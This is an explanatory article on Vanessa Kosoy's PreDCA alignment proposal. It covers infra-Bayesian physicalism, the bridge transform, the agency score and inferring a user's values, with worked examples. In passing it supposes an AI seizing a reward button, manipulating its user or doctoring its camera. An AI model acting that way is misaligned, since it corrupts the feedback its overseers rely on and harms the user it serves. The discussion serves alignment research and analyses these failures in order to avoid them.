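# PreDCA: Identifying a Human User's Values as a Computation

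## What PreDCA proposes and the ideas it builds on

PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of intelligent agents, set it out in 2022 and revised it in 2023 under the name Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). Under the proposal, an AI works out who started it, infers that person's values from how they acted before the AI existed, and then pursues those values. Nobody has built such a system, and PreDCA remains an informal specification whose underlying mathematics is only partly developed.

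### The problem of pointing at a person's values

Suppose Ana wants a powerful AI to act on her behalf. If she writes down her values, she will leave out many that she never thought to mention, and a strong optimizer can find plans that satisfy the list but appal her. If she instead presses a reward button whenever she is pleased, the AI has a reason to seize the button, or to manipulate her into pressing it no matter what it does. A questionnaire fails in the same way, because an AI that can alter the answers, or Ana herself, can score well without doing her any good.

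Having the AI watch Ana removes the button but leaves other problems, which Kosoy describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. The AI sees what Ana did, but not what she would have done in situations that never came up. It is also unclear where Ana begins and ends. Her outputs might be her muscle contractions or the signals crossing the surface of her brain, and her inner monologue might or might not count. If engineers give the AI readings from sensors on her muscles, it may learn to refer to the sensors instead of to Ana.

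PreDCA's answer is to treat Ana as a program. Before the AI was switched on, her brain was already running a computation that determines what she would do in every situation, including those she never encountered. If the AI can find this program in its model of the universe and work out which goals the program's behaviour serves, it needs no button or form. It also gains nothing by drugging, deceiving or dismantling Ana afterwards, because the program that counts ran before the AI was switched on. This protection depends on identifying the right program, since an AI that picks the wrong one will serve the wrong goals.

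### The steps

In Kosoy's 2022 outline the AI goes through its hypotheses about what the universe is like. Within each one it does the following, and the last step combines the results:

1. Find the programs that the universe runs, and pick out the agents among them, meaning the programs whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal.
2. Find the precursors: agents that, by acting differently, could have prevented the AI from existing.
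3. Classify the precursors. If one of them is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis, which is probably a false story in which some other agent is simulating the AI's surroundings. Otherwise decide which precursors are human.
4. Infer what the human precursors value.
5. Choose the course of action that does best across the remaining hypotheses, judged in each by the values of the people found there.

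Many people besides Ana count as "human precursors", including her great-grandparents and many strangers, because they too could have stopped the AI. Kosoy soon added a method for singling out the user, roughly the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. In the 2023 version, the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. Otherwise, it counts the utility of the single user it found.

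These steps define what the AI should optimize, and Kosoy says explicitly that they are not the algorithm that does the optimizing. Similarly, "the shortest route through these forty towns" defines an answer without giving a method for finding it, and a driver can find a nearly shortest route without comparing every one. Kosoy hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate the PreDCA definition, much as existing learning algorithms approach ideal behaviour in small problems without tracking every hypothesis. She does not know the details of that algorithm and expects to begin describing it only after much more progress on the underlying theory.

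### How the proposal developed

PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a framework in which hypotheses describe the whole universe and give the agent no special place in it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced IBP in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, published in late 2021. Kosoy explained the ideas with much less notation in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

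PreDCA began in 2022 as a short online note, to which Kosoy added a recorded talk and several amendments. Most readers learned about it from other people's summaries. A researcher who writes as carado summarized the talk in writing, including its formulas, and Martín Soto then wrote a summary for people who knew alignment but not the mathematics. Soto presented the objections in a companion piece, *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*.

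In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, Kosoy called PreDCA "the most promising direction I know at present to solving alignment". Kosoy also wrote that the strongest objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism is that its monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never count as a loss, appears to contradict human preferences.

PreDCA got its new name, physicalist superimitation (PSI), in 2023. Kosoy uses "superimitator" for an agent that receives another agent's complete way of behaving and pursues the same goals significantly better, and "physicalist" refers to the proposal's dependence on IBP. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls the case for a mathematical theory of agents much more robust than the case for PSI specifically. An undated funding page for her research group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning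 agents*, describes PSI as "one candidate approach" and says the group works mainly on learning theory, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions among several agents. Work on the foundations has continued, and Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that drop the monotonicity requirement.

### Policies, utilities and uncertainty

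PreDCA uses a handful of technical terms over and over, and Ana's journey to work is enough to illustrate them.

A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations. For example, Ana cycles when it is dry, takes the bus when it rains, and rings a colleague if the bus never comes. Ringing a colleague is part of her policy even if the bus has never failed. A record of Ana's commutes covers only a few of the cases in her policy, so we also want her program, which covers all of them.

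A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. On a wet morning, Ana might give 10 to arriving dry by bus, 5 to arriving soaked by bicycle, and 0 to standing at the stop for an hour. For each option, an agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the largest total.

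A prior is the probability an agent gives to each possibility before seeing the evidence. Suppose that on an October morning, before opening the curtains, Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. That is her prior, and she revises it when she looks outside.

An AI that has to consider the whole universe needs a general principle for setting its prior, and Kosoy uses simplicity. The description complexity of a thing, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A timetable with a bus every ten minutes from six until midnight can be described in one line, but if the same number of buses ran at irregular times, the description would have to list nearly every departure. A simplicity prior, which is a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another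 starts out about a million times less likely.

Sometimes an agent has no good grounds for any single probability. Say a new company takes over Ana's bus route, and all she can tell is that the chance of the bus turning up lies somewhere between 40% and 90%. This is Knightian uncertainty. The bus is then worth between 4 and 9 in expected utility, against a certain 5 for the bicycle. If she split the difference at 65%, the bus would be worth 6.5 and she would wait for it. Infra-Bayesianism, the decision theory on which IBP rests, has her guard against the worst case instead. Writing C for the set of probability distributions she allows, she chooses the policy π that maximizes

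min over P in C of E_P[U | π],

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives that policy. For the bus the minimum is 4, so she cycles in the rain. If the company is in fact 90% reliable, this caution costs her 4 points a trip. In return she has a floor: whatever the true chance is, provided it lies in her range, she does at least as well as the worst case promised.

Averaging over the range can keep an agent from learning a pattern it could otherwise find. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable pattern and the odd-numbered bits do something the agent has no hypothesis for. If the agent wrongly treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, their poor fit can distort its judgement of the even bits, so it fails to learn the pattern. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the pattern without assuming anything about the odd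 bits. An AI reasoning about a universe that contains it always faces a similar problem, because it cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself.

The last term is counterfactual, which refers to a what-if question, such as whether Ana would have been late if she had missed the bus. An infra-Bayesian agent answers it by keeping only the distributions in its set in which she missed the bus and checking what follows. If every distribution makes it certain that she caught the bus, none are left and the question has no usable answer. PreDCA relies heavily on counterfactuals of this kind. The AI has to ask what would be different in the world if a certain program had returned another result, or if a certain person had acted otherwise, so it must start with Knightian uncertainty about the result or the action. Kosoy's example is the question of whether the universe is running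 2+2. If the answer to 2+2 is fixed in advance, the AI has no alternative to compare it with, and the test returns "yes" everywhere.

### Why the AI needs a view from outside

An ordinary reinforcement learner, an AI that learns from rewards by trial and error, lacks the concepts to carry out these steps. It takes actions and receives observations and rewards, and its hypotheses are rules for predicting those observations and rewards. The best-known idealized version is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that combines a simplicity prior with expected-utility maximization. Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian because the framework sharply separates the agent from everything else, much as Descartes separated mind from matter.

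The laws of physics alone therefore do not qualify as a hypothesis for a Cartesian agent. They describe particles and fields, but the agent needs predictions about the pixels of its own camera. It has to add what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate between physical quantities and its inputs and outputs. These rules are complicated, probably more so than the laws, so a preference for simple hypotheses no longer favours simple physics.

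A Cartesian agent should also take some very strange physics seriously, such as the possibility that the constants of nature change whenever someone throws a towel over its camera. In the agent's own terms, "every pixel is black" is a short description, so adding that condition to a law of physics takes only a few bits. A physicist would not take the possibility seriously, because "this camera is covered" is a long and arbitrary condition when written in terms of particles and fields.

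Kosoy and Appel argue that bridge rules could be hard to learn even if they amount to only perhaps a few thousand bits. An ideal learner would pick them up after a correspondingly modest number of mistakes, but practical learners can make far more than one mistake per bit. In a game where the agent must guess a password of n bits and is told only whether the whole guess was right, the time needed grows like 2^n, with about a thousand possibilities for 10 bits and a million for 20. The example proves that extra complexity can make learning impractically slow, but not that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords. Kosoy and Appel had also not yet proved that their own framework learns any faster.

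Cartesian agents pose other problems for PreDCA. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as given, so the question of where it came from has no meaning for it. Its hypotheses start at its first observation, so they cannot include "the person who switched me on". It also cannot properly value things it never sees, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. One could turn this into a goal about observations by taking the average number of sufferers given what the agent has seen, but that blends together different possible universes and ties the goal to one agent's senses. Ana sees through her eyes and the AI through its camera, and no natural prior covers both. Kosoy concludes that in this framework one cannot even say what it would mean for the two of them to have the same preferences.

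A Cartesian AI can still predict Ana very well, and its internal workings might include an excellent model of her. But each of its hypotheses is a rule connecting actions with observations, and the framework provides no way to identify part of that rule as Ana and determine what she wants.

IBP starts from a bird's-eye view instead. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs, and the AI appears in it, if at all, only as part of the universe. To predict what its camera will show, the AI looks for places where the universe is running the AI's own source code, which it knows. It should expect to see the inputs that arrive there. This search uses an operation called the bridge transform, which applies to any program, so the AI can look for Ana in the same way.

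## Finding which programs a universe runs

To find Ana's program in a model of the universe, the AI needs a rule for deciding when part of the physical world is running a program. Ana's neurons, unlike a calculator, have no display that people can read. Kosoy told Filan that the universe runs a program when the physical world would look different if the program had a different output, and the bridge transform makes this rule exact.

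### Programs, physical states and hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel begin with a finite list of programs and a finite set of possible outputs. An assignment gives every program on the list an output, and Γ is the set of all assignments. With three programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. Only one of them, written y, is true. The false ones stay in Γ because the AI cannot work out everything in advance. If one of the programs checks whether 91 is prime, an AI that has not done the division needs some assignments where the answer is yes and others where it is no.

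Each program on the list includes its input, so "Ana's program on a wet morning" and "Ana's program on a dry morning" are separate entries. Some programs never halt, so they return no output. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about this at first, then let every assignment give such programs an output. No physical event can contradict this invented output, so the AI stays uncertain about it without harm.

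Φ is the set of physical states, each of which covers the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. For example, one hypothesis may describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of quantum fields.

A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is an assignment from Γ and x is a state from Φ. Because the AI has Knightian uncertainty, Θ is a set of probability distributions over these pairs. Kosoy and Appel also allow distributions whose probabilities sum to less than 1, which they call contributions, and they require that whenever Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. The transform deletes some of the probability, and what remains must still qualify as a belief.

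The AI needs a joint belief about programs and physics because the links between them carry all the information about which programs the universe runs. Suppose Ana types a long multiplication into her phone. The AI may know neither the product nor the digits on the screen, but it can be confident that they match. The prior covers hypotheses with every sort of link, including none, and the AI narrows them down as evidence comes in, so no engineer has to write the links in by hand.

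### The bridge transform

The transform takes Θ, a belief about pairs (y, x), and returns Br(Θ), a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new variable α is the set of assignments that the physical history x leaves open. A program counts as running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. If the assignments give it different outputs, the physical history does not determine its output.

A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) when it meets two conditions:

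- Membership: θ gives probability only to triples in which y is in α. The true assignment has to be among those that physics leaves open.
- Relabelling: take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they were. Delete the triples in which s(y) lies outside α, then drop α from the rest. The resulting contribution over pairs must belong to Θ, and this must hold for every choice of s.

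The relabelling condition formalizes the "would look different" test. If α leaves two assignments open, then replacing one with the other while keeping the physical history fixed must give a result that Θ already allowed.

### One program and one lamp

In a simple example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}, and a single lamp is off or on, so Φ = {off, on}. The AI has complete Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

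Suppose that, under the AI's hypothesis, the lamp copies the output. Θ then allows only the pairs (0, off) and (1, on), in any proportions. If the lamp is on and α contains both assignments, the triple is (1, {0, 1}, on). Relabelling 1 as 0 turns this into (0, {0, 1}, on), which is not deleted because 0 is in α. Dropping α then leaves (0, on), which Θ does not allow, so the original triple fails. The triple (1, {1}, on) passes, because the same relabelling puts the output outside α. The relabelled triple is deleted, and the empty remainder belongs to every Θ. So α must contain only one assignment, which means the program runs.

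If the lamp is unplugged, it is off whatever the program returns, so Θ allows both (0, off) and (1, off). Relabelling (1, {0, 1}, off) gives (0, off), which Θ allows, so α may contain both assignments and nothing shows that the program runs.

Nothing shows that the program doesn't run, either, since (1, {1}, off) also passes. Kosoy and Appel accept this asymmetry because a finer description of the same room might reveal some tiny component that does depend on the output. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a simple quantum agent, finds the same asymmetry. One can always extend a model of the physical world to include a copy of the agent with any given history, so the highest probability that such a copy exists is always 1. The informative number is the highest probability that no such copy exists. The monotonicity principle comes from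 this asymmetry in the transform.

A faulty lamp falls in between. Say it lights with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 20% if the output is 0. Whatever the program returns, the lamp is on at least 20% of the time and off at least 10% of the time, so 30% of its behaviour is the same either way. The other 70% copies the output. For a hypothesis of this kind, with one program and full uncertainty about its output, Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability of the program's not running is

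1 − d(φ₀, φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions over physical states under the two outputs, and d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For the faulty lamp d is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3.

With more programs, α can also record facts that don't amount to any program running. Suppose there are two programs and the lamp lights only when their outputs agree. If it is lit, the largest α that passes is {00, 11}. The physical world then determines that the outputs match but not what they are, so neither program counts as running. Kosoy and Appel call such programs entangled. This is why α has to be a set of assignments, as a list of running programs could not record that the two outputs agree.

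### Why ordinary probability is not enough

If the AI has already worked out that the program returns 1, Θ for the unplugged lamp allows only (1, off). Relabelling (1, {0, 1}, off) gives (0, off), which Θ rules out, so α must be {1} and the program counts as running. Whenever a hypothesis allows only one output for a program, as with 2+2, the program counts as running even if the lamp is always off or always on.

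An uncertain AI gets the same result if it expresses its doubt as a single probability distribution. Suppose it gives each output a probability of one half, with the lamp unplugged. Θ then contains the distribution with one half on (0, off) and one half on (1, off), along with the smaller contributions. If α = {0, 1} for both halves, relabelling every 0 as 1 puts all the probability on (1, off), where Θ allows only one half, so the result does not fit. If α = {0} for the first half and α = {1} for the second, the same relabelling moves the first half outside its α, the deletion removes it, and the remaining half fits.

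Any belief in this Br(Θ) whose probabilities add up to 1 must therefore put all of them on single assignments. This means the program counts as running, even though the lamp has no plug and the AI doesn't know the output. In general, with ordinary probabilities, almost every program always counts as running, so an AI looking for Ana would find every conceivable person along with her. Knightian uncertainty avoids this because Θ then contains distributions that put the full probability on either output, so the relabelled belief can still be in Θ.

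The result about certainty still poses a problem. If the AI's knowledge of an output is enough to make a program count as running, then whether it runs seems to depend on the observer, whereas IBP is supposed to treat no observer as special. Kosoy and Appel offer a partial answer. The AI is part of the universe, so once it has learned that the output is 1, its memory holds a physical record of this. A different agent who knows that the AI reasons well would have to agree that the record is there. The lamp example looks so odd partly because its Φ describes a lamp and leaves out the AI's memory. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that whether a program runs may be objective in some sense, and they want a more formal theory of this. PreDCA would benefit from such a theory, since an AI that disagrees with Ana about which computations exist can't be sure of pursuing the same goals as she does.

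### How well founded the definition is

Kosoy and Appel's intuition for the transform is that one may freely change the outputs of programs as long as the facts fixed by physics stay the same, but they say its justification lies mostly in its mathematical properties. Replacing the physical state with α and applying the transform again adds nothing new, as one would hope if α already holds everything that physics fixes about programs. If one program's output is a function of another's, one can leave out the dependent program and work out its status afterwards, with the same result. Making the physical description more detailed also never removes a computation found with a coarser one.

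However, averaging hypotheses can hide computations. Suppose the program runs in two hypotheses, but the lamp copies the output in one and shows the opposite in the other. If the AI blends the two equally before applying the transform, the lamp can be on half the time whatever the output, and the evidence that the program runs disappears. So the AI has to transform each hypothesis separately and then combine the results. It would have to do this anyway, because hypotheses with different Φ have no common set of physical states to average over.

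The relabelling condition is the part most open to revision. It quantifies over every function from Γ to Γ, so a single relabelling can change the outputs of a thousand unrelated programs, even though an assignment is made up of separate outputs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* concedes that this "doesn't feel fully principled as of now", though its results might still hold if the definition changed.

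Those results are the closest the transform has come to a test on real physics. The model consists of an agent with a memory tape and a quantum environment, and the transform is used to determine which versions of the agent, with which observations on the tape, the universe contains. Textbook quantum mechanics gives each sequence of observations a probability, and the transform's answers agree with it when that probability is extreme. If a set of observations is very unlikely by the textbook rule, the highest probability that no version of the agent makes them is close to 1, and if the set is very likely, that number is close to 0. In general, though, the highest probability that a version does not exist is not exactly the textbook probability of not seeing its sequence, and several versions with different records can exist at once. So the transform gives sensible answers here, at least for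 clear-cut cases in a small model.

### How the AI finds itself and Ana

The AI's own source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own code with "red room" as the input, and supposes first that the output is "raise the left hand", then that it is "raise the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent uses its own code for this test instead of bridge rules.

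The same test works for Ana. Her program on the input "the bus never came" returns the act of ringing a colleague. If under some hypothesis the physical world would differ had the program returned something else (her hand would move differently, and no phone would ring), then the universe is running that part of Ana. If the bus has never failed to come, this part of her program has never run, and the transform won't show it as having run. Every assignment in Γ still gives this part an output, and the AI must use those assignments to work out what she would have done. With another program in the lamp's place, the transform also shows which programs affect which, and PreDCA uses this to trace who could have prevented the AI.

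### Caring about a computation

An AI that can identify running programs can also have goals about them. Kosoy and Appel express such goals as a loss function L(y, α), where the set α encodes which programs run and y, an element of α, gives their outputs. The function assigns a number to every such pair, and lower numbers are better.

Suppose Ana is on a walking holiday, out of reach of any camera, and the AI cares only about whether she gets a hot dinner tonight. Let D be her program with her experiences up to the moment the plate arrives as input. Set L = 0 if all the assignments in α agree on the output of D, so that D runs, and L = 1 otherwise. The AI assumes the worst case that its uncertainty allows, so a plan's expected loss is the highest probability that D does not run. If this loss is 0.7 when the AI does nothing and 0.2 when it books her a mountain hut with a kitchen, it books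 the hut. A more demanding L could also depend on y, and be 0 only if D runs and its output is Ana asking for a second helping.

L contains no sensor readings. The AI uses them as evidence about which hypothesis is right, but if it doctored its own camera to show Ana eating soup, D would be no more likely to run, so the loss would not fall.

The loss is defined over programs rather than physical states because Γ does not depend on the physics, whereas Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next. A loss over y and α therefore means the same thing under every hypothesis. With a loss over physical states, every hypothesis would need a translation from its own states into statements like "Ana eats dinner", which quantum field theory has no term for. Such a translation is a bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel show that it brings back the earlier absurdities. Once the AI has a ready-made term for paperclips,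 it takes only a few bits to add that a constant of nature doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

Goals about physical objects then need to be rewritten as goals about computations. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and it contains small moving patterns called gliders. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that wants gliders. This agent counts a stretch of the game's history as real if the universe runs the computations that take each cell from one step to the next. For an agent that wants diamonds, they similarly suggest choosing a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and having the agent care about the computations that make up that theory. They left open what to do if the theory involves chance.

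This commits the AI to a contested philosophical position. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes it as the view that something exists if and only if a certain computation is instantiated anywhere, in any way. On this view, a perfect simulation of Ana eating dinner is worth exactly as much as the dinner. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a simulation of a classical one, and a classical universe containing a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that such an AI's loss function could not really distinguish the two. If someone cares whether their family is made of flesh or software, L cannot express that preference.

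### Information about a program without the program

Soto objected that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which may differ from the programs it runs. For example, suppose program P looks for a model of a formal theory T, which would show that T is consistent, and program Q looks for a contradiction in T. Both have a time limit, and the AI knows that exactly one of them will succeed within it. Then the result of either program determines the result of the other.

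If a computer runs P and lights a lamp when P succeeds, the AI's hypothesis allows only two pairs: P succeeds, Q fails and the lamp is on, or P fails, Q succeeds and the lamp is off. As with the simple lamp, α has to be a single assignment. That assignment includes an output for Q, so Q counts as running even though nobody has built a machine that looks for contradictions. The AI can't avoid this by ignoring the link between P and Q, because an AI that missed such relations would be bad at mathematics and have a poor model of the world. Soto doubted that a patch would be enough, because the behaviour follows so naturally from the framework that a real fix would probably change the framework substantially.

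In the discussion that followed, Soto gave a version of the example that involves a person. Suppose Q simulates a person in a room with a computer that searches for a contradiction in T and gives the person an electric shock if it finds one. Q outputs whether the person screamed. P is the same search for a model as before. The two outputs still determine each other, so Soto asked whether the AI would conclude, when someone runs P, that there is a person in a room who may be shocked.

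Kosoy replied that it does not, because a person involves far more than one bit. If the room or a simulation of it exists, the universe is also running everything else that the person's program returns, such as each word and movement before the result comes in. P's result gives information only about the scream, so α contains many assignments that disagree about these other outputs. A variant of P could return them too, but the transform would not count the variant as running because the information is not there. Soto accepted the answer.

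The reply protects PreDCA from its most damaging failure, in which the AI finds people who are not there because some machine elsewhere happens to settle a fact about them. It also explains why the AI can know a good deal about Ana without creating a second Ana. Knowing that she hates cold soup rules out some outputs of her program but leaves a huge number open. To create a second Ana, the physical world would have to fix her program's outputs in full detail, and on the computational view of existence, she would then really be there.

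The reply does not resolve Soto's original example, because Q's final result still counts as running when only P has a machine. If the goal concerned the search itself, the loss could be defined over Q's intermediate steps, most of which P's result does not determine. The detail in those steps would then keep the search from counting as running when only P has a machine, just as detail keeps the person in the room from appearing out of nowhere.

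## Scoring agents and inferring what they want

The bridge transform leaves the AI with many running programs but does not show which ones have goals. They include Ana's program, but also the ones in her phone's calculator and the thermostat on her wall. The AI considers how well a program's behaviour serves some goal and how many bits it takes to state that goal. It then uses a single calculation to identify which programs are agents and what they want.

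### The agency score

Take a program G, and write G* for the policy it actually follows. To judge G by a utility function U, the AI compares G* with policies drawn at random from a reference distribution, ξ. In *PreDCA* (2022), the write-up of Kosoy's talk, carado gives the formula as

g(G|U) = −log Pr over π from ξ of [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)].

Here U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if the policy π replaced G's own, and the corner brackets mark where the replacement happens. With base-2 logarithms, g is in bits. It is 3 if one in eight random policies does at least as well as G*, and about 10 if only one in a thousand does.

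The explanation carado gives in words reverses the inequality in the formula, describing the probability as the chance that a random policy does worse than G*. On that reading, an agent with the best of 1,024 equally likely policies would get a g of about 0.001, and one with the worst would get infinity. The formula is correct and agrees with the definition in Kosoy and Appel's original article, which uses a loss function instead of a utility function, and so has ≤ instead of ≥.

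Kosoy and Appel's version also includes a prior over hypotheses. To evaluate a policy, the AI applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, keeps only the cases in which G's outputs agree with that policy, and takes the worst expected loss that its remaining uncertainty allows. The AI therefore judges Ana by what it could expect her policy to achieve rather than by her luck. If she takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, the AI does not count a dry day against her.

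The outputs have to agree with the policy only on real histories, meaning those in which the universe also ran G's earlier steps. Without this restriction, the evaluation of a policy would also depend on what copies of the agent with fake memories did. For example, if somebody simulated Ana with a false memory of robbing a bank, whatever that copy did next would count. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of this restriction tentative because they had proved only one result in its favour.

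Only the order in which U ranks the policies affects g, so doubling every utility does not change it. Kosoy and Appel found no obvious counterpart to AIXI in their framework, because g cannot be infinite there. They expected agents with arbitrarily high finite g to exist, since an agent could read its own source code and search all policies for one that is very nearly the best, but they left the proof for later. PreDCA does not need an ideal agent, because the person it is meant to help is not ideal.

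### From a score to a goal

Any behaviour looks perfect by some standard. The example in carado's *PreDCA* is a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. The AI therefore has to charge each goal for its description complexity, K(U), and it gives U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr over π from ξ of [U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*)].

Dividing by that probability is the same as multiplying by 2^g, so a goal's weight is 2^(g − K(U)), and each extra bit in the exponent doubles it. The exponent, g(G|U) − K(U), also measures how much of an agent G is, so a program that scores low for every goal isn't much of an agent.

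The rule closely resembles Bayes' theorem. The factor 2^(−K(U)) is a simplicity prior over goals, and dividing by the probability in the formula acts roughly like a likelihood. If Ana had drawn policies from ξ until she got one that serves U at least as well as her actual policy does, the chance of ending up with her actual policy would be ξ(G*) divided by that probability, and ξ(G*) is the same for every U. The analogy is imperfect because the threshold depends on Ana's own performance. If she serves a goal badly, a great many policies do at least as well, so that goal gets little credit.

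The AI can only estimate these numbers, because no program can calculate K for every input and nobody could list all the policies a human could follow. A small case avoids both difficulties.

### Ten apples

On each of ten days, a greengrocer offers Ana a red apple or a green one. A policy here is just a list of ten choices, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 such lists. Treat them as equally likely, and let the goal "choose red", worth one point per red apple, cost 4 bits. (The 4 is made up. A real figure would depend on the programming language.)

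If Ana takes the red apple every time, hers is the only one of the 1,024 lists that does that well, so g is log2(1,024) = 10 and her score is 10 − 4 = 6. If she takes one green apple, 11 lists do at least as well: the ten with one green apple, including hers, and the one with none. Then g is log2(1,024/11), about 6.5, and her score drops to about 2.5.

| Red apples out of ten | Lists that do at least as well | g | Score for "choose red" |
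|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 176 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 | −3.3 |

If Ana chose seven red apples, the AI would do better to conclude that she doesn't care which she picks. A utility function that gives every list the same value makes all 1,024 equally good, so g is 0. If indifference takes 1 bit to state, it scores −1, which is higher than the score for "choose red".

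Nine red apples and a green one on day six are harder to interpret. Ana may want red apples and have slipped, or she may want red apples except on day six. Specifying one day in ten adds log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, which brings the second goal's description to about 7.3 bits. Her list is the only one that perfectly fits that goal, so g is 10 and the score is about 2.7, compared with 2.5 for the slip. If these were the only two candidates, the AI would put the odds at about 52 to 48 that she really wanted the green apple.

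That calculation leaves out the bits needed to express "except on". Adding just one bit would change the odds to about 35 to 65, so the conclusion depends on a detail of the programming language.

A longer record doesn't help the AI tell a mistake from a preference. With one green apple in n days, n + 1 lists of choices do at least as well by "choose red", while naming the exceptional day takes log2(n) bits. Before overhead, the weights of the exception and the slip are in the ratio n + 1 to n, which approaches a tie as n grows.

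A goal that included a short reason for the exception would score better. If the red apple on day six was bruised, and "red unless bruised" takes 6 bits to describe, that goal scores 4, which is better than both of the others.

Kosoy suspected that the utility function is somewhat ambiguous whenever an agent is imperfect, and thought the ambiguity could probably be resolved arbitrarily or with a cautious rule. An arbitrary choice would be fine for apples. It is less comfortable if the exception is the one evening Ana screamed at her son, because the choice would determine whether we interpret her as having lost her temper or as having got what she wanted.

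### When the best-fitting goal is a copy of Ana's brain

A commenter on carado's *PreDCA* asked what the reference distribution should be. The commenter pointed out that if all action sequences are equally likely and a person takes more actions than there are bits in a specification of their brain, the formula seems to give an absurd best-fitting utility function. That function would be 1 for acting exactly as that brain would and 0 for anything else.

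For example, suppose Ana's brain takes 1,000 bits to specify, which is far too few but keeps the numbers readable, and her real goal takes 50. She makes a series of two-way choices and serves her real goal in 90% of them. If all policies are equally likely, each choice adds about 0.53 bits to g for the real goal. Each choice adds a full bit for the brain-copy goal, because only one policy satisfies it, and the 1,000-bit penalty for specifying her brain applies only once.

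After 1,000 choices, the real goal scores about 485 and the copy scores 0. The copy overtakes it at around 2,000 choices, and after 10,000 it leads by about 9,000 to 5,270. The AI settles more firmly on the wrong answer as it learns more about what Ana would do, and her full policy covers far more than 10,000 choices.

An AI with this goal would be no use to Ana. Her current policy, which includes losing her temper, would already score as high as any other under that goal, so the AI would have nothing to improve.

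### Favouring simple policies

The problem comes from treating all policies as equally likely. Kosoy and Appel had already suggested using a simplicity prior for ξ instead, and the version of the 2022 score in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses one. Under this prior, each policy π has a probability of roughly 2^(−K(π)).

This puts a ceiling on g. Ana's own policy always belongs to the set of policies that do at least as well as hers, so the probability in the formula can't fall much below 2^(−K(G*)). It follows that, up to a constant,

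g(G|U) ≤ K(G*).

If Ana's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, g can't go much above 1,000 however many choices she makes. The brain-copy goal reaches that limit, but it also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and subtracting those leaves a score of about zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same argument to dismiss contrived goals under ADAM, the agency measure that Kosoy proposed in 2023. Ana's real goal still takes only 50 bits to describe. If policies that serve it as well as hers have a combined probability of about 2^(−600), it scores 550, far more than the brain-copy goal.

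The change also fixes a second problem with the table. The complexity penalty rules out the goal "be exactly this table", because a full description of the table is very long, but it doesn't rule out "stay still", which is short. If all policies are equally likely, a table that stays put on 10,000 occasions when it might have moved gets a g of 10,000 and scores far higher as an agent than Ana. With a simplicity prior, "do nothing" is one of the most likely policies, so the table's g is only a few bits and its score is close to zero.

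Ana's score for her ten red apples also falls, because the policy "always take red" is about as short as the goal "choose red". If both are 4 bits long, g is at most about 4, and her score goes from 6 to roughly 0. That seems right, since a vending machine jammed on red would have produced the same ten apples. To get a high score now, an agent needs a goal much shorter than the policies that achieve it.

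A simplicity prior removes the worst overfitting, but it doesn't tell the AI which of Ana's small departures from a goal she intended. If she chooses a green apple only on day six, then "choose red" and "choose red except on day six" both score about zero or below, so the scores barely distinguish a slip from a preference.

It also creates a problem, because description complexity ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation is hardly longer than the rules of chess, though it would take more than the age of the universe to make a move. Perfect chess therefore counts as a simple policy, and a perfect player would get a low g. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a similar objection to ADAM, arguing that some very capable agents might score poorly because explicit optimization algorithms are short. Kosoy agreed that this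 was important and said it was why she regards the version with unlimited computation as a toy model. A realistic version of either ADAM or the 2022 score would have to account for computing time as well as program length.

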